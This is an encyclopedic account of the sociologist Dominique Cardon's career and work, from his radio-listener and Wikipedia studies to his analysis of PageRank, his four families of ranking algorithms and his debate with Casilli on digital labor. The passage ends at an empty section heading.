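# Dominique Cardon: career and work, from Orange Labs to the Sciences Po médialab

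## Training, first research and a post in a telephone company's laboratory

Dominique Cardon (born 1965) is a French sociologist of the internet, algorithms and artificial intelligence. The algorithms he studies mostly rank, recommend or predict. He spent about twenty years in the research laboratory of the telephone operator France Télécom, later renamed Orange. He then became a professor of sociology at Sciences Po, a Paris university specialising in the social sciences, and director of its médialab, where sociologists, engineers and designers study digital technology together.

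People interested in AI usually come to Cardon through his work on the web. Search engines and social networks were early mass users of machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data rather than from a programmer. Cardon's lecture *Politique des algorithmes* (2015), given in Martinique, already dealt with what happens to the statistics behind the web once such techniques become widespread. Three years later, Kerche and Henriques interviewed him for the Brazilian student journal Revista Habitus. In the interview, *Pour penser une sociologie du numérique*, he said he would rather say "machine learning" than "artificial intelligence", since in his view it is only machine learning. He also said that sociologists have reason to take an interest because learning systems work from records of what users do, so a population's habits enter the calculation and the results then affect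 those habits.

### What is known of his training

Cardon's employment is easier to establish than his education. When interviewers asked about his academic path, he started with the industrial laboratory and mentioned no degree or thesis. Conference organisers and publishers who introduced him during his Orange years did not mention one either. Vecam (2006), a French association concerned with the social side of digital technology, gave his posts and research interests. IW3C2's *Dominique Cardon*, a 2012 note from the body behind the World Wide Web conferences, gave the same kind of information and a list of his writings. Neither mentions a doctorate or a habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral students. He may still have them, since short notices often leave degrees out.

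In the interview, Cardon says that he spent twenty years in industry "avant de revenir à Sciences Po" (before coming back to Sciences Po). Taken literally, this would mean that he had studied or taught there before. But earlier in the same answer he says only that he "arrived" there, and he was speaking in a noisy café. He may have meant only that he returned to university life, and nothing else in the interview settles the question.

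A doctorate listed under the name Cardon belongs to Vincent Cardon, a sociologist at the university in Amiens, not to Dominique. *CV Cardon octobre2017* (Vincent Cardon, 2017) lists his thesis on how performing artists grow older in their work, which he defended in July 2011 at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a Paris graduate school of social science. The two are easy to confuse because Vincent Cardon also worked briefly at Orange's laboratory and has published research about the web. His most read article on the journal platform Cairn.info is a study of online consumer reviews.

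### Listeners' letters to a radio programme

Dominique Cardon first studied how people speak in public on the radio. *'Dear Menie.' Emotions and engagement of Menie Grégoire's listeners* (Cardon, 1996) examines letters to the host of the first French "radio-confession" programme, which RTL broadcast from 1967 to 1981. Every afternoon from three to half past three, Grégoire talked live with three or four anonymous callers. Switchboard operators selected them, and only people with trouble in their intimate life, family or work got on the air. Grégoire would console them, play the therapist or accuse. Rival stations copied the format at once, and television took it up later. The format also set off a long quarrel about modesty, voyeurism and manipulation.

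Cardon left that quarrel to the participants and asked what position the programme put a listener in. Someone facing a suffering person cannot easily avoid responding, but a listener at home hears the same plea and can do nothing about it. Cardon adopted a hypothesis from the sociologist Luc Boltanski's 1993 book on the display of suffering, that the confusion comes from the listener's inability to close this distance. On Cardon's account, listeners are therefore alone with emotions they cannot act on, the scene begins to seem less real to them, and they start to wonder about the real motives of the benefactor at the microphone.

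The letters let him see how people found a place for themselves all the same. He distinguished three forms of engagement:

- pity, which goes with consolation as the way to treat a personal problem in public;
- appropriation, which goes with understanding;
- indignation, which goes with a demand for justice.

He concluded that what an audience learns from a programme cannot be separated from the emotions it feels while listening and the justifications it gives for listening. People who write to a radio host are not a representative sample of listeners, so their letters can show which kinds of engagement existed but not how common each one was.

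Boltanski was a leading figure in pragmatic sociology, a French school that studies how people act, judge and criticise in concrete situations, and takes their reasons seriously. Critical sociologists instead look behind those reasons for a social position or a relation of power. Cardon asked what Grégoire's listeners were doing when they wrote, and treated their pity or anger as a judgement they could explain and defend. A critical sociologist would have asked whose interests the programme served and what it kept its listeners from seeing.

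More than twenty years later, he described his approach to the digital world in much the same terms. He told Kerche and Henriques that it comes from a pragmatic sociology attentive to the plurality of actions and individuals, and that people have much more agency than others credit them with. He called the critical approach justified but not the best one. The drawback of his choice is that a constraint people do not notice will not show up in the reasons they give. Cardon seems aware of this, since he says in the same interview that Instagram gives its users a real power to present themselves but also spreads norms of beauty and happiness that can be very alienating.

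Cardon kept working on his earlier subject after he moved on to the web. In 2016 he and Jean-Philippe Heurtin published a book on the Téléthon, a French charity broadcast. Ircam, the Paris institute for music and acoustics, lists the book among his main works in its note *Dominique Cardon*. Later researchers have also connected the two fields. In *Des « vraies gens » aux « followers »*, Olivesi and Hubé begin their discussion of political speech in digital media with readers' letters, street interviews and radio phone-ins, citing Cardon's 1995 work for the phone-ins.

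The study of Grégoire's listeners came out in Réseaux, a French journal subtitled "communication, technology, society". Its English edition printed the 1996 translation. The journal treats everyday equipment as a subject for social science. For example, *Présentation* (Flichy and Simon, 1992) introduced an entire issue on the uses of the telephone. Cardon became a regular contributor. According to La Vie des idées, a French online review of books and ideas, he edited the journal's special issues on online social networks (December 2008) and Web 2.0 (March 2009).

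### Sociologists among three thousand engineers

Cardon moved from radio to some sociology of work when he joined the research arm of France Télécom. He doesn't say what year that was. Festival della Mente's *Dominique Cardon* (2016), a speaker note from an Italian festival, still listed him at Orange, so his "twenty years" must have begun around the mid-1990s, when the web arrived in France. The laboratory was called CNET, the national centre for telecommunications studies, under the state telephone service, then France Télécom R&D, and finally Orange Labs.

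Cardon recalls a small team of sociologists at the telephone company's laboratory, among three thousand engineers who worked on signal processing, voice and teleconferencing. He says that people who design a technology always come to wonder how it will affect its users and society. The engineers put this question in the language of innovators, which is not necessarily that of sociologists, but it was a constant concern in the laboratory, and the company employed the sociologists to work on it.

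In *Le client du poste téléphonique*, Boullier (2010) recalls when Michel Callon, Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour were developing their sociology of innovation in Paris. An account of an invention could then end when the product reached the market, Boullier writes, because marketing was only beginning, in the early 1980s, to steer product design in competitive industries. Users became a subject of research as companies found that they needed to know about them.

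Orange has published a portrait of another of its sociologists, Anca Boboc, that describes the day-to-day work. Questions come from inside and outside the group. The researcher reads what others have found, carries out the study, and then gives the company practical answers and writes articles for scientific journals. Boboc's first study, in 2002, was about the future of the landline in business. Between 2011 and 2013 she took part in a large study of corporate social networks, which used Orange's own internal network, Plazza, as a field site.

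Working among engineers also gave Cardon a second intellectual influence, science and technology studies, which examines how scientists and engineers work and how their products and society shape each other. Latour is the field's best-known French representative. Cardon says the laboratory made him receptive to it because he could watch technical people at work and ask what they were trying to achieve and what worried them. He concluded that anyone who wants to criticise an algorithm well has to understand how it works, and he has kept to that rule since. The field fits easily with pragmatic sociology, since researchers in both look closely at what people are doing before judging it. In science and technology studies, they also give the machines this attention.

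Cardon found it strange that digital subjects were easier to study in an engineers' laboratory than in a university. He attributes this to the division of French sociology into fields such as education, work, organisations, the family and health, which leaves little room for the digital. This is a fair description of sociology departments, but less so of French universities as a whole, where researchers in information and communication sciences, a separate discipline, had been studying the uses of new technologies since the 1980s. In 2018 Cardon thought some of this reluctance persisted. He warned that undergraduates who tried machine learning as a method would probably meet professors who did not take it seriously, partly because its results are harder to verify than those of the usual statistical tests.

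### The university posts

Cardon also had an academic affiliation throughout these years. Vecam described him in 2006 as a sociologist in the usage laboratory of France Télécom R&D and an associated researcher at the centre for the study of social movements (CEMS) at EHESS. IW3C2 listed the same two affiliations in 2012, with the laboratory under its new name. An associated researcher takes part in a centre's research but is employed elsewhere. The centre suited Cardon's work at the time, which was on activists who used the internet.

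When Cardon gave his lecture in Martinique in November 2015, the organisers introduced him as a sociologist at Orange Labs and "professeur associé" at Marne-la-Vallée, the university east of Paris. It is unclear what year he took up the university post. He says he divided his time equally between the university and the laboratory.

English-language notices tend to mistranslate this title. Both Festival della Mente and Personal Democracy's *Dominique Cardon*, a speaker's page from an American conference on politics and technology, call him an "associate professor". In the United States, that is normally a full-time, mid-career academic, often with tenure. A French professeur associé has a main job elsewhere and is hired by a university for professional experience, usually part-time and for a fixed term. The nearest French equivalent to the American rank is the maître de conférences, a permanent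 member of staff. The title therefore shows that Cardon taught at Marne-la-Vallée while Orange employed him, but not that he had risen through the academic ranks there or held a doctorate.

Orange's sociologists commonly had a university affiliation as well. *Sociologie d'internet* (Beuscart, Dagiral and Parasie, 2016), a textbook, lists Jean-Samuel Beuscart as a researcher at Orange Labs and an associated researcher at LISIS, a university laboratory. It lists his co-author Sylvain Parasie as a maître de conférences at Marne-la-Vallée who also works at LISIS.

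### What the post gave, and the question of independence

Besides the company of engineers, the laboratory offered data on a scale that few sociologists could have collected themselves. In *From sociology with algorithms, to sociology of algorithms*, Prieur describes work with two Orange Labs researchers, Alina Stoica-Beck and Zbigniew Smoreda, on three million "ego-networks", each made up of one person's contacts and the ties among them. Cardon also wrote with Smoreda about maps and the new kinds of data behind them. The job left time for research that led to books and journal articles, though not every sociologist there could do this full-time. *Thomas Beauvisage*, a note from SASE, an international society for the study of economic life, describes one colleague's activities as including both internet research and market studies.

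Cardon reports that Orange did not interfere with his work, but he said so after he had left, about an arrangement that had suited him. The company stood to gain even from work it did not direct. In the portrait that Orange published, Boboc says that the exchange with the academic world helps the firm's image as a "humane and responsible provider".

His choice of subjects is better evidence of his freedom. Over those twenty years he wrote about activists, Wikipedia, a television charity and the way Google ranks pages, and a telephone company is unlikely to have ordered most of that work. Because of his outside affiliations and his place at Réseaux, academic colleagues as well as managers read and judged it. But nearly all of these subjects lay outside Orange's business, and a French operator loses little when its sociologist critically analyses an American search engine. Cardon's publications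 show that he was free to study other people's systems, but they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened had he published a critical study of Orange's own.

Cardon gives designers and users more credit than many critics of the platforms do, which could suggest that two decades among engineers made him too sympathetic to them. But he had already given Menie Grégoire's listeners that kind of credit in his work on radio, which by his own account came before the laboratory.

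## Studies of activists, Wikipedia and social networks, about 2000 to 2010

### The World Social Forum and activist media

According to the dates he gave Kerche and Henriques, Cardon spent much of 2000 to 2004 researching the World Social Forum in Brazil. The Forum was a yearly gathering of the alter-globalization movement, which opposes free-market globalization and wants international cooperation on other terms. The first three forums met in Porto Alegre, starting in 2001, and drew tens of thousands of people. Cardon wrote about them with Christophe Aguiton, an Orange researcher and prominent activist in the movement.

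Aguiton and Cardon asked how so many organisations could run the World Social Forum together without a leadership. They traced the Forum's history and the different ways it had organised itself, according to P2P Foundation's *World Social Forum as New Model of International Governance*, a short summary of one of their papers. Participants decided by consensus and let nobody speak for the Forum as a whole. They wanted it to be both an open space for discussion and a place to plan action, which caused constant tension. Aguiton and Cardon found the Forum unstable, but thought it had adapted to criticism well enough to cope with later difficulties too. Aguiton had a stake in that conclusion because he was an activist.

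The internet served activists as a model as well as a tool. Cardon recalls that cooperation on software looked like a desirable form of society, and that some activist groups adopted it in their own organisation. Interest in the media also grew quickly. Vecam notes that the 2001 forum had no theme on communication, but by 2003 one of the five themes was "media, culture and counter-hegemony".

*Médiactivistes* (2010), by Cardon and the sociologist Fabien Granjon, is about activists who criticise the media by making their own. Granjon had also been studying how French activists used the internet. One of the book's ideas is an "expressivist" critique of the media, in which the remedy for a narrow press is to let more people speak for themselves, rather than to correct what journalists write. Suberbie (2023) uses the term for activists who run their own outlets on Facebook, where they publish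 alternative news and attack the big media groups.

### Weak cooperation

Unlike people who travel to a forum, most people who put their photographs online do not set out to cooperate, yet together they produce large and useful collections. In *The Strength of Weak Cooperation*, Aguiton and Cardon (2007) tried to explain how this happens on "Web 2.0", the name then used for blogs, social media and other services whose users supply the content. The title plays on "the strength of weak ties", the sociologist Mark Granovetter's finding that acquaintances can be more useful than close friends as sources of new information.

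In their account, a person first publishes something for personal reasons, such as a taste, a photograph or an opinion. Strangers who see it can comment on it or add to it, and the people involved discover a common interest. Cooperation therefore comes after publication and needs no prior agreement or public spirit. Tagging was their best example. Users label their own bookmarks or pictures to find them again, and together the labels become a classification that nobody designed. This works when a service attracts a great many people and lets each contribute very little, as the extract in P2P Foundation's *Contemporary Individualization is Relational* explains.

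In *The Internet and its Democratic Virtues*, Cardon (2012) borrows an explanation of the scale of such projects from the American writer Clay Shirky. In an ordinary association, people who share values first coordinate, and have something to share only afterwards. Coordinating takes a lot of effort because people have to align their plans and their time, and agreeing on a collective interest takes even more. Online, people share first, which takes almost no effort, and then coordinate only with those they happen to find.

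In *The Strength of Weak cooperation* (2008), Prieur, Cardon and colleagues applied the idea to the photo site Flickr and described the variety of uses that together produce its rich content. The study illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, since they chose a site where the collection had already succeeded. The theory also explains how cooperation starts better than how it lasts. Cardon himself says that weak cooperation only rarely turns into strong cooperation, which has shared norms and people who take on collective tasks.

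### How Wikipedia's editors watch one another

Cardon and Julien Levrel studied Wikipedia in an article on "participatory vigilance" (Réseaux, 2009). They asked how an encyclopaedia that anyone can change stays reliable when no editor approves the articles. Cardon extended their analysis in *Discipline but not Punish*, a later chapter in English that draws on thousands of pages of discussion between contributors and on other researchers' statistics.

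Anyone who can write on Wikipedia can also correct everybody else. Newcomers submit what they take to be the definitive article, and within a short time others have cut it, a program has reformatted the footnotes, and it carries notices that sources are needed. Anyone can revert, or cancel, a change with one click. Contributors keep watchlists of the articles they care about, and volunteers patrol the most recent changes around the clock. To keep a text in place, its author has to defend it on the article's discussion page. The others usually cite the rule they think the author has broken, so people learn the rules while arguing, without first reading a manual.

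Sanctions rise in steps:

1. Another contributor corrects the text or reminds the author of a rule. This settles the great majority of conflicts.
2. If the two cannot agree, a mediator steps in. Anyone can volunteer. There may be a vote in which each participant gives a reason, but the administrator who decides can go against the majority.
3. In rare cases the dispute reaches the Arbitration Committee, a small elected group that can act against persons.

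The committee judges behaviour, so an editor who was right about the article can still be punished for insulting an opponent. Contributors may criticise what someone wrote, but not the person's competence or motives, and a professor cannot win a dispute by citing a degree. Contributors do not have to settle what is true, because the rules require only that a reliable outside source supports the statement and that the article gives rival views their due weight.

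In his work on Wikipedia, Cardon draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as pastures and fisheries. She found that people are more willing to contribute when they can themselves watch and sanction the other members. Cardon adds, from science and technology studies, that the software also shapes how people take part. People often arrive to fix one mistake, and the discussion pages, alerts and edit histories gradually turn some of them into encyclopaedists, so they need not have been unusually altruistic to begin with.

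Wikipedia developed its rules as it grew. Its predecessor, Nupedia, used certified experts and finished no more than 20 articles in a year. The first Wikipedians, many of them academics, worked almost without rules. In August 2001, publicity on the technology site Slashdot brought in a crowd of newcomers who behaved differently, and the founders' habits had to be written down as policy.

Cardon's account of the procedures is detailed and convincing, but the evidence that they produce good articles is weaker. He cites studies that found higher quality in articles with more edits and more editors, but well-known subjects may attract both editors and good sources. Vigilance also fails when nobody checks an article. In 2005, a biography linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the assassination of John F. Kennedy stayed online for months, and contributors afterwards wrote a policy on articles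 about living people.

Cardon also discusses the bureaucracy that results from Wikipedia's reliance on procedure. Experienced editors can intimidate others with rules and jargon, and he quotes a newcomer who wrote about a village monument and ran into a quarrel over copyright and the article's title. The community responded by adding another rule, "Don't bite newcomers".

### What users reveal, and to whom

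Social network sites mainly display the person, whom Wikipedians try to keep out of the discussion. Cardon's *Le design de la visibilité*, a short version of an article in Réseaux (2008), starts from two behaviours that surprised the companies that ran online services: users showed everybody details that the companies had expected them to keep for friends, and they looked for people they did not know.

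Cardon compared the sites along two dimensions. One runs from what a person is, such as age, sex or marital status, to what a person does or makes, and the other from real life to an imagined self. The scheme has five types, and Cardon credits its origin to his colleague Nicolas Pissard.

| Type | What users reveal | To whom | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding screen | A form with search criteria, and more in conversation | One chosen person at a time | Meetic, a dating site |
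| Chiaroscuro | Private and daily life | Friends and their friends, while others have trouble finding it | Skyblog, a blog site popular with French teenagers |
| Lighthouse | Tastes, skills and works | Everyone | Flickr |
| Post-it | Where they are and what they are doing | A small circle | Twitter, as people used it in 2008 |
| Magic lantern | An invented character | Other users of the virtual world | Second Life |

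Networks of contacts are small on chiaroscuro sites, where most members already know each other, and long and loose on lighthouse sites, where "useful" friends mix with real ones. Cardon therefore doubted that companies could merge everybody's contacts into a single "social graph". Facebook was the difficult case, since its users were beginning to mix friends, colleagues and strangers under their real names. He noted that people differ greatly in their skill at exposing themselves while staying in control.

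The scheme describes what sites are built for and does not measure how many people use them that way. In an interview on the LCI Education website after the Arab uprisings of 2011, Cardon said that the principle still held. But he now used Twitter to illustrate high visibility, where people plan their self-presentation and find it hard to address friends and the public at once. The types were still useful for describing Twitter's move from one towards another.

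### *La démocratie Internet* and the charge of optimism

Teenagers on Skyblog wrote on pages that anyone could open, but counted on strangers not finding them. Cardon built a political argument on this difference between what people can see and what they do see. He presented it at a forum in Grenoble in May 2009 and published it that November as an essay, Cardon (2009), *Vertus démocratiques de l'Internet*. The 2012 text on weak cooperation quoted above is the essay's English translation. He followed it a year later with a book of about a hundred pages, Cardon (2010), *La démocratie Internet*, subtitled "promises and limits".

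At newspapers and broadcasters, professionals decide what deserves public attention before it is published. On the web, people publish first and the selection comes later, when readers link to a page or pass it on. A page can be accessible to everyone without being public in the older sense, and most pages rank so low that hardly anyone sees them. Ponce Lara's review of *La démocratie Internet* summarizes the thesis as the claim that the internet opened up a closed dialogue between journalists and professional politicians.

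Cardon sees a benefit even in the obscurity, because people who expect few readers try out rants, jokes and confessions. He thought that search engines would threaten this speech if they exposed all of it. He later suggested to his interviewer, only as a hypothesis for someone to test, that half-private talk on Facebook might have led people to speak more freely before the Arab uprisings.

In the essay, Cardon also describes the limits. Inviting people to participate favours those who are already active and educated. Links concentrate on a few sites, so the most prominent topics on the web differ little from those in the traditional media. Friends and colleagues can now watch each other, and commercial interests distort the tools that rank pages. Cardon says the first theorists were so hopeful because they were describing users like themselves, who were mostly white, male, Western and well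 educated.

In a review, *Lecture de La démocratie Internet de Dominique Cardon*, Vitali Rosati (2010) compared the book with the film about Facebook's beginnings, in which the young engineers ask no political questions and care only that their platform is cool. This is hard to reconcile with Cardon's claim that the internet's history built a political code into it. Another reviewer, Krzątała-Jaworska (2012), asked in *Internet* whether the internet complements representative democracy or offers an alternative to it. Cardon's essay does little to answer this, because he writes much more about who gets to speak than about how speech leads to decisions.

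Cardon himself conceded to Kerche and Henriques in 2018, "Nous étions très optimistes" (we were very optimistic), referring to the years of the World Social Forum and the hope that activists could organise as programmers did. He was not retracting his 2010 book. The book's optimism lies mainly in its proposed remedy, since he recommends reaffirming the early internet's principles for a much larger and more mixed public and assumes that they will still work there.

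The same interviewers asked whether the web had contributed to the rise of extremist speech. Cardon agreed that one could say so. He said that when the web arrived, mostly the left and far left used it to get around the established media, and everyone called that liberation. Now part of society was on the far right and used the web in the same way. People might think the worst of its opinions, he said, but he would not condemn their expression on grounds that nobody had applied to the left. He wanted the law to be very severe on incitement to racial hatred and on antisemitism, but otherwise he still considered the opening of public speech a gain. He also pointed out that television and the major newspapers remained at the centre of the information system.

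This defence of the right to speak is consistent, but it is less convincing on how speech spreads. In 2010 Cardon relied on readers to sort the web by linking openly to what they valued, but a private WhatsApp group has no editor or public ranking. He came close to this problem at the end of the interview, when he discussed Jair Bolsonaro and Brazil, where he had once studied the Forum. He described an educated, well-informed population and another that voices its resentment in WhatsApp conversations. He said that digital technology offered no solution to this split and might even be making it worse.

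## Research on algorithms and the debate with Antonio Casilli, 2010 to 2015

### From readers to rankings

In 2010, Cardon described a web on which readers select what deserves attention by linking to it. Search engines count these links for most people, and their engineers decide what to count and how much weight to give it. In *La démocratie Internet*, Cardon wrote that ranking algorithms contain principles of classification and views of the world, and that people moving around the web do not always suspect how much the algorithms steer them. Cavallari (2015) quotes this passage in *À quoi rêvent les algorithmes ?*, a review of a later book by Cardon.

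Ranking became his main subject over the next five years. In 2011 he published an article on the "order of the web" in the journal Médium. Merzeau, in the same journal, cites him for the point that other rankings, starting with audience counts taken from older media, soon complicated the order set by search engines.

### How PageRank turns links into authority

Cardon's best-known article on the subject, *Dans l'esprit du PageRank* (2013), traces Google's original method of ranking web pages, PageRank, to two older traditions. In sociometry, researchers map a group by recording who chooses whom. In scientometrics, they measure scientific work by its citations. Eugene Garfield proposed a citation index for science in 1955, and in 1976 Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin gave more weight to citations from influential journals. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, applied the same reasoning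 to the web in 1998, treating a link as a judgement by another publisher.

Earlier search engines relied mostly on the words on a page, measuring how densely the search term occurred. According to the summary of the article in Tari's course slides, *sociologie du lien hypertexte* (2025), this made the web "a vast lottery". An author can repeat a word as often as they like, but needs other people to link to their page.

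The usual formula is:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

- PR(p) is the score of page p.
- N is the number of pages in the collection.
- q stands for each page that links to p, and Σ means adding up the terms for all of these pages.
- L(q) is the number of links on page q, which divides its score equally among the pages it links to.
- d is the damping factor, a number between 0 and 1, usually 0.85.

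The formula can be read as a model of a reader who clicks on links at random. The reader follows a link on the current page with probability d, and otherwise jumps to a random page in the collection. A page's score is the share of time this reader spends there in the long run. Since each score depends on the others, a computer starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

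Take three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With d = 0.85, every page receives 0.15/3 = 0.05 before counting any links, so:

- PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)
- PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2
- PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × (PR(A)/2 + PR(B))

The scores are about 0.39 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.40 for C, so C ranks first. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores higher because its link comes from C, which has the highest score and links to nothing else. B's link comes from A, whose score is split between B and C. If B has the most visits, a ranking by visits would put B first. Neither ranking is wrong, since one is based on links and the other on visits.

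Cardon calls PageRank a "machine morale" (moral machine) because its designers built in a preference for pages that other publishers have judged deserving. Sire (2023), in *Censure, plateformes numériques et algorithmes*, similarly points out that Google's engineers made choices that others could have made differently. He adds that the algorithm was fairly simple and transparent in 1998 but is now extremely complex and opaque. The example therefore shows the original principle but could not reproduce Google's current results.

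Google described links as votes and PageRank as promoting democracy. This form of democracy is unusual because votes from important pages count for more and only people who publish pages can vote. The formula also gives a link from a hostile critic the same weight as one from an admirer.

Cardon argues that links work as judgements only if the algorithm does not influence the people who create them. They should link to a page because they find it useful, without thinking of its rank. He identifies three rules by which Google tried to protect this condition: it separated paid links from ordinary results, did not adjust individual rankings by hand, and encouraged publishers to ignore the algorithm.

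In the three-page example, B's owner could create a fake page, D, that links only to B, and replace B's link to C with a link to D. B's score would rise to about 0.42 and C's would fall to 0.08, although no independent publisher had changed their mind about either page. A single fake page would have very little effect on the real web, so people who try this build networks of them.

Cardon thought that such strategies and the sheer number of new users were making PageRank's order increasingly fragile. Google's engineers kept changing the algorithm in response, and they also began to fit results to each user's past behaviour. In the passages that Cavallari quotes, Cardon describes this as a move from authority to efficiency, and warns that Google's commercial strategy could conflict with its claim to neutrality. Personalised results made that claim harder to defend, because people who typed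 the same words could now get different lists.

### Four families of calculation

In *À quoi rêvent les algorithmes* (What do algorithms dream of?, 2015), Cardon extended the analysis from one algorithm to four families, which he sorted by where the calculation stands in relation to the web. The "dream" in the title is the kind of society that a way of calculating presupposes. APDEN's *L'algorithme, une notion info doc à didactiser*, a text for teachers, reproduces his table of the four families. The table below adds the ways people can cheat.

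| Family and position | What it counts | What it favours | Example | How people game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity, beside the web | Visits and clicks | The choice of the largest number | Audience figures | Automated or paid visits |
| Authority, above the web | Links, weighted by their source | Recognition by other publishers | PageRank | Fake sites that link to the target |
| Reputation, inside the web | Likes, shares, followers and ratings | The power to get others to respond | Facebook, Twitter, TripAdvisor | Bought fans and false reviews |
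| Prediction, below the web | Traces of behaviour, such as clicks and purchases | What similar people did next | Amazon's recommendations | False traces, such as staged purchases |

In the example, B ranks first by popularity and C by authority. A ranks first by reputation if readers share it most often. Prediction gives no single order for all readers. A reader whose past clicks resemble those of people who later opened B will see B, and another reader may see C.

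Cousin (2016), in *Dominique Cardon, À quoi rêvent les algorithmes*, stresses that each family of algorithms responds partly to the weaknesses of another. Counting clicks treats each click as a vote, but in Cardon's view the winners tend to be conformist and mediocre. Ranking sites by links was supposed to identify quality instead, but the most cited sites also become the most visited, so the measure of authority moves back towards measuring popularity.

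Likes extended the vote to people without a website. They also gave the platforms control of the votes, since, according to Tari's slides, the like is a proprietary link whereas the hypertext link is a common good. Likes are also much easier to pursue. Google tries to keep users from thinking about its calculation, while social networks display the numbers so that people can measure themselves. Cardon concludes that people have to earn visibility in the world of authority but can manufacture it in the world of likes. *Travailleurs du like, faussaires de l'e-réputation* (Beauvisage and Mellet, 2016) describes a market in fake fans and followers with its own products and internal organisation.

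Designers of predictive systems get around this by paying less attention to what people say. Cardon distinguishes signals, which people send deliberately, such as a status update, from traces, which they leave behind, such as a location or the speed at which they read. He finds the algorithms most effective when they use traces to connect signals. In online advertising, a program auctions the visitor's profile while a page is loading, and advertisers' robots bid according to how likely similar visitors were to click. The auction takes less than 100 milliseconds. Its promoters, who have an obvious interest in the figure, report that it performs 30 per cent better than a human media planner.

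Some correlations have no theory behind them. Cardon reports that insurers noticed that customers who buy felt pads for their table legs are generally cautious, and could offer them lower premiums. A retailer can infer from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant before she has told anyone. These are estimates based on other people's behaviour, so they can be accurate on average but wrong about a particular customer.

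Official statisticians describe people by social category, such as occupation or age bracket. The new calculations are meant to do without these categories and treat people only as individuals. They work, however, because people who think of themselves as free and unique behave in regular ways. Cardon connects this regularity with the habitus, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the lasting dispositions that make conduct predictable. He also asks whether algorithms work because people are already regular or because recommendations make them so. Accurate predictions alone cannot settle the question, since either explanation would account for them.

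Cardon asks only that services explain the priorities behind their rankings and that outsiders be able to check that no hidden interest distorts the results. He does not expect algorithms to take over people's lives, because he thinks users are more varied, and wander more, than someone studying a single platform would suppose.

Both reviewers accepted the four families. Cavallari found the contrast between authority and reputation very well drawn and the one between signals and traces promising. He also preferred Cardon to the philosopher Éric Sadin, who condemns algorithms in the name of a natural freedom. But he thought Cardon did not address the philosophical questions, such as what remains of choice and responsibility when a program has calculated someone's future.

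Cousin values the book for avoiding denunciation, but he calls the idea that people could govern themselves through such calculations a pious hope, partly because less than 1 per cent of those active on the web get more than 90 per cent of the visibility. He also worries about solidarity when calculations are based only on individual conduct. In the insurance example, if careful customers pay less, others pay more, whatever the reason for their conduct.

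Cardon later revised part of this account in *What Are Digital Reputation Measures Worth?* (Cardon, 2021), arguing that designers increasingly neglect reputation measures, which are fragile and hard to standardise, in favour of popularity and personalised prediction. The four families are still useful for telling measures apart, but they were never equally stable.

### Whether being online is work

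Predictive systems need the traces people leave online, and companies earn money from those traces. This raises the question of whether leaving them is work, and by the early 2010s many researchers thought it was. Beraud (2017), in *Du travail à façon de la multitude au coopérativisme*, describes this change of mood with a phrase borrowed from Cardon, "Internet était sympa, il ne l'est plus" (the internet was nice, and it no longer is).

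Cardon debated the question with Antonio Casilli in a short book, *Qu'est-ce que le digital labor ?* (2015). Casilli, an Italian-born sociologist, first trained as an economist in Milan, then spent time in circles dominated by a strand of Marxist thought centred on work. He moved to France in 2001 and, at the time of the book, taught at Télécom ParisTech, an engineering school. Both men worked among telecommunications engineers, but they took opposite approaches to the subject.

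"Digital labor" does not mean employment in the technology industry here. Casilli (2015), in *Digital Labor*, his half of the book, applies the term to the everyday activity of people who use social platforms, apps and connected devices. He gives three grounds for calling it work:

1. It produces value, which the owners of the platforms appropriate.
2. A contract governs it, namely the terms of use that people accept when they sign up.
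3. The platforms measure it, with indicators of popularity, reputation and status.

The conditions do not include skill or effort. Casilli even suggests that simply being connected may be the purest case, since a phone sends data that a company can use while the phone's owner does nothing in particular.

Casilli's best example, Google's reCAPTCHA, requires a little more from the user. To log in to some websites, people had to prove they were human by deciphering distorted words, and without knowing it they helped digitise texts for Google Books. Later versions had them read house numbers for Street View or match images to improve computer vision. He compares this with Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for very small tasks, where companies pay a few cents for similar work.

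Casilli also adapts the Canadian theorist Dallas Smythe's argument that commercial television sells its audience to advertisers. On social media, Casilli says, users are both the merchandise and the workers who produce it. He would change the saying "if it's free, you're the product" to "if it's free, you're working there".

Cardon objected that this misses users' own motives. People post a photograph to show it to friends or to strangers who share their taste, and they would not recognise themselves as unpaid employees. The objection follows from his earlier theory of weak cooperation, in which people publish for personal reasons and the collective value comes later. In his view, a sociologist who starts from the company's revenue reverses this order and replaces users' explanations with his own.

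Casilli's chapter can be read as a reply. He does not deny that people are generous online, but he says that research on participation and sharing had left out who profits from their generosity. Following the Israeli researcher Eran Fisher, he describes digital labor as combining high exploitation with low alienation. The platforms extract a lot of value because they leave users' friendships and affections intact. On this view, users can be expected to enjoy themselves, so their enjoyment is not evidence against exploitation.

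Simonet (2018) strengthens this reply in *Travail gratuit*, which starts from feminist analyses of housework and examines unpaid work that people do in the name of love. Someone who cooks for their family out of affection has still cooked a meal, so motive alone cannot show that an activity isn't work.

But this doesn't show that every profitable activity is work, and Casilli's three conditions are too loose. A supermarket with a loyalty card earns money from its customers' habits, binds them by terms and conditions, and records what they buy, yet few people would say the customers work there. The conditions fit reCAPTCHA well, because the company sets a task that people would never do for its own sake. Cardon's objection is strongest for conversations between friends, which the conditions fit badly. In *Le digital labour, extension infinie ou fin du travail ?*, Broca (2017) treats the debate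 as part of a wider tendency to present more and more social activities as labour.

Cardon and Casilli could also agree on how to tax or share the money made from users' data while disagreeing on whether to call users' activity labor. Casilli rejects computer scientist Jaron Lanier's proposal to pay users a small royalty for each piece of data because it would turn personal data into private property. He regards the data as the product of a community and prefers a basic income. He also welcomes a proposal, in a 2013 report for the French finance ministry, to tax digital companies where they regularly collect users' data. Casilli sees this as recognition of digital labor, but a government could adopt the tax without deciding that users' activity is labor.

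### The evidence from click workers

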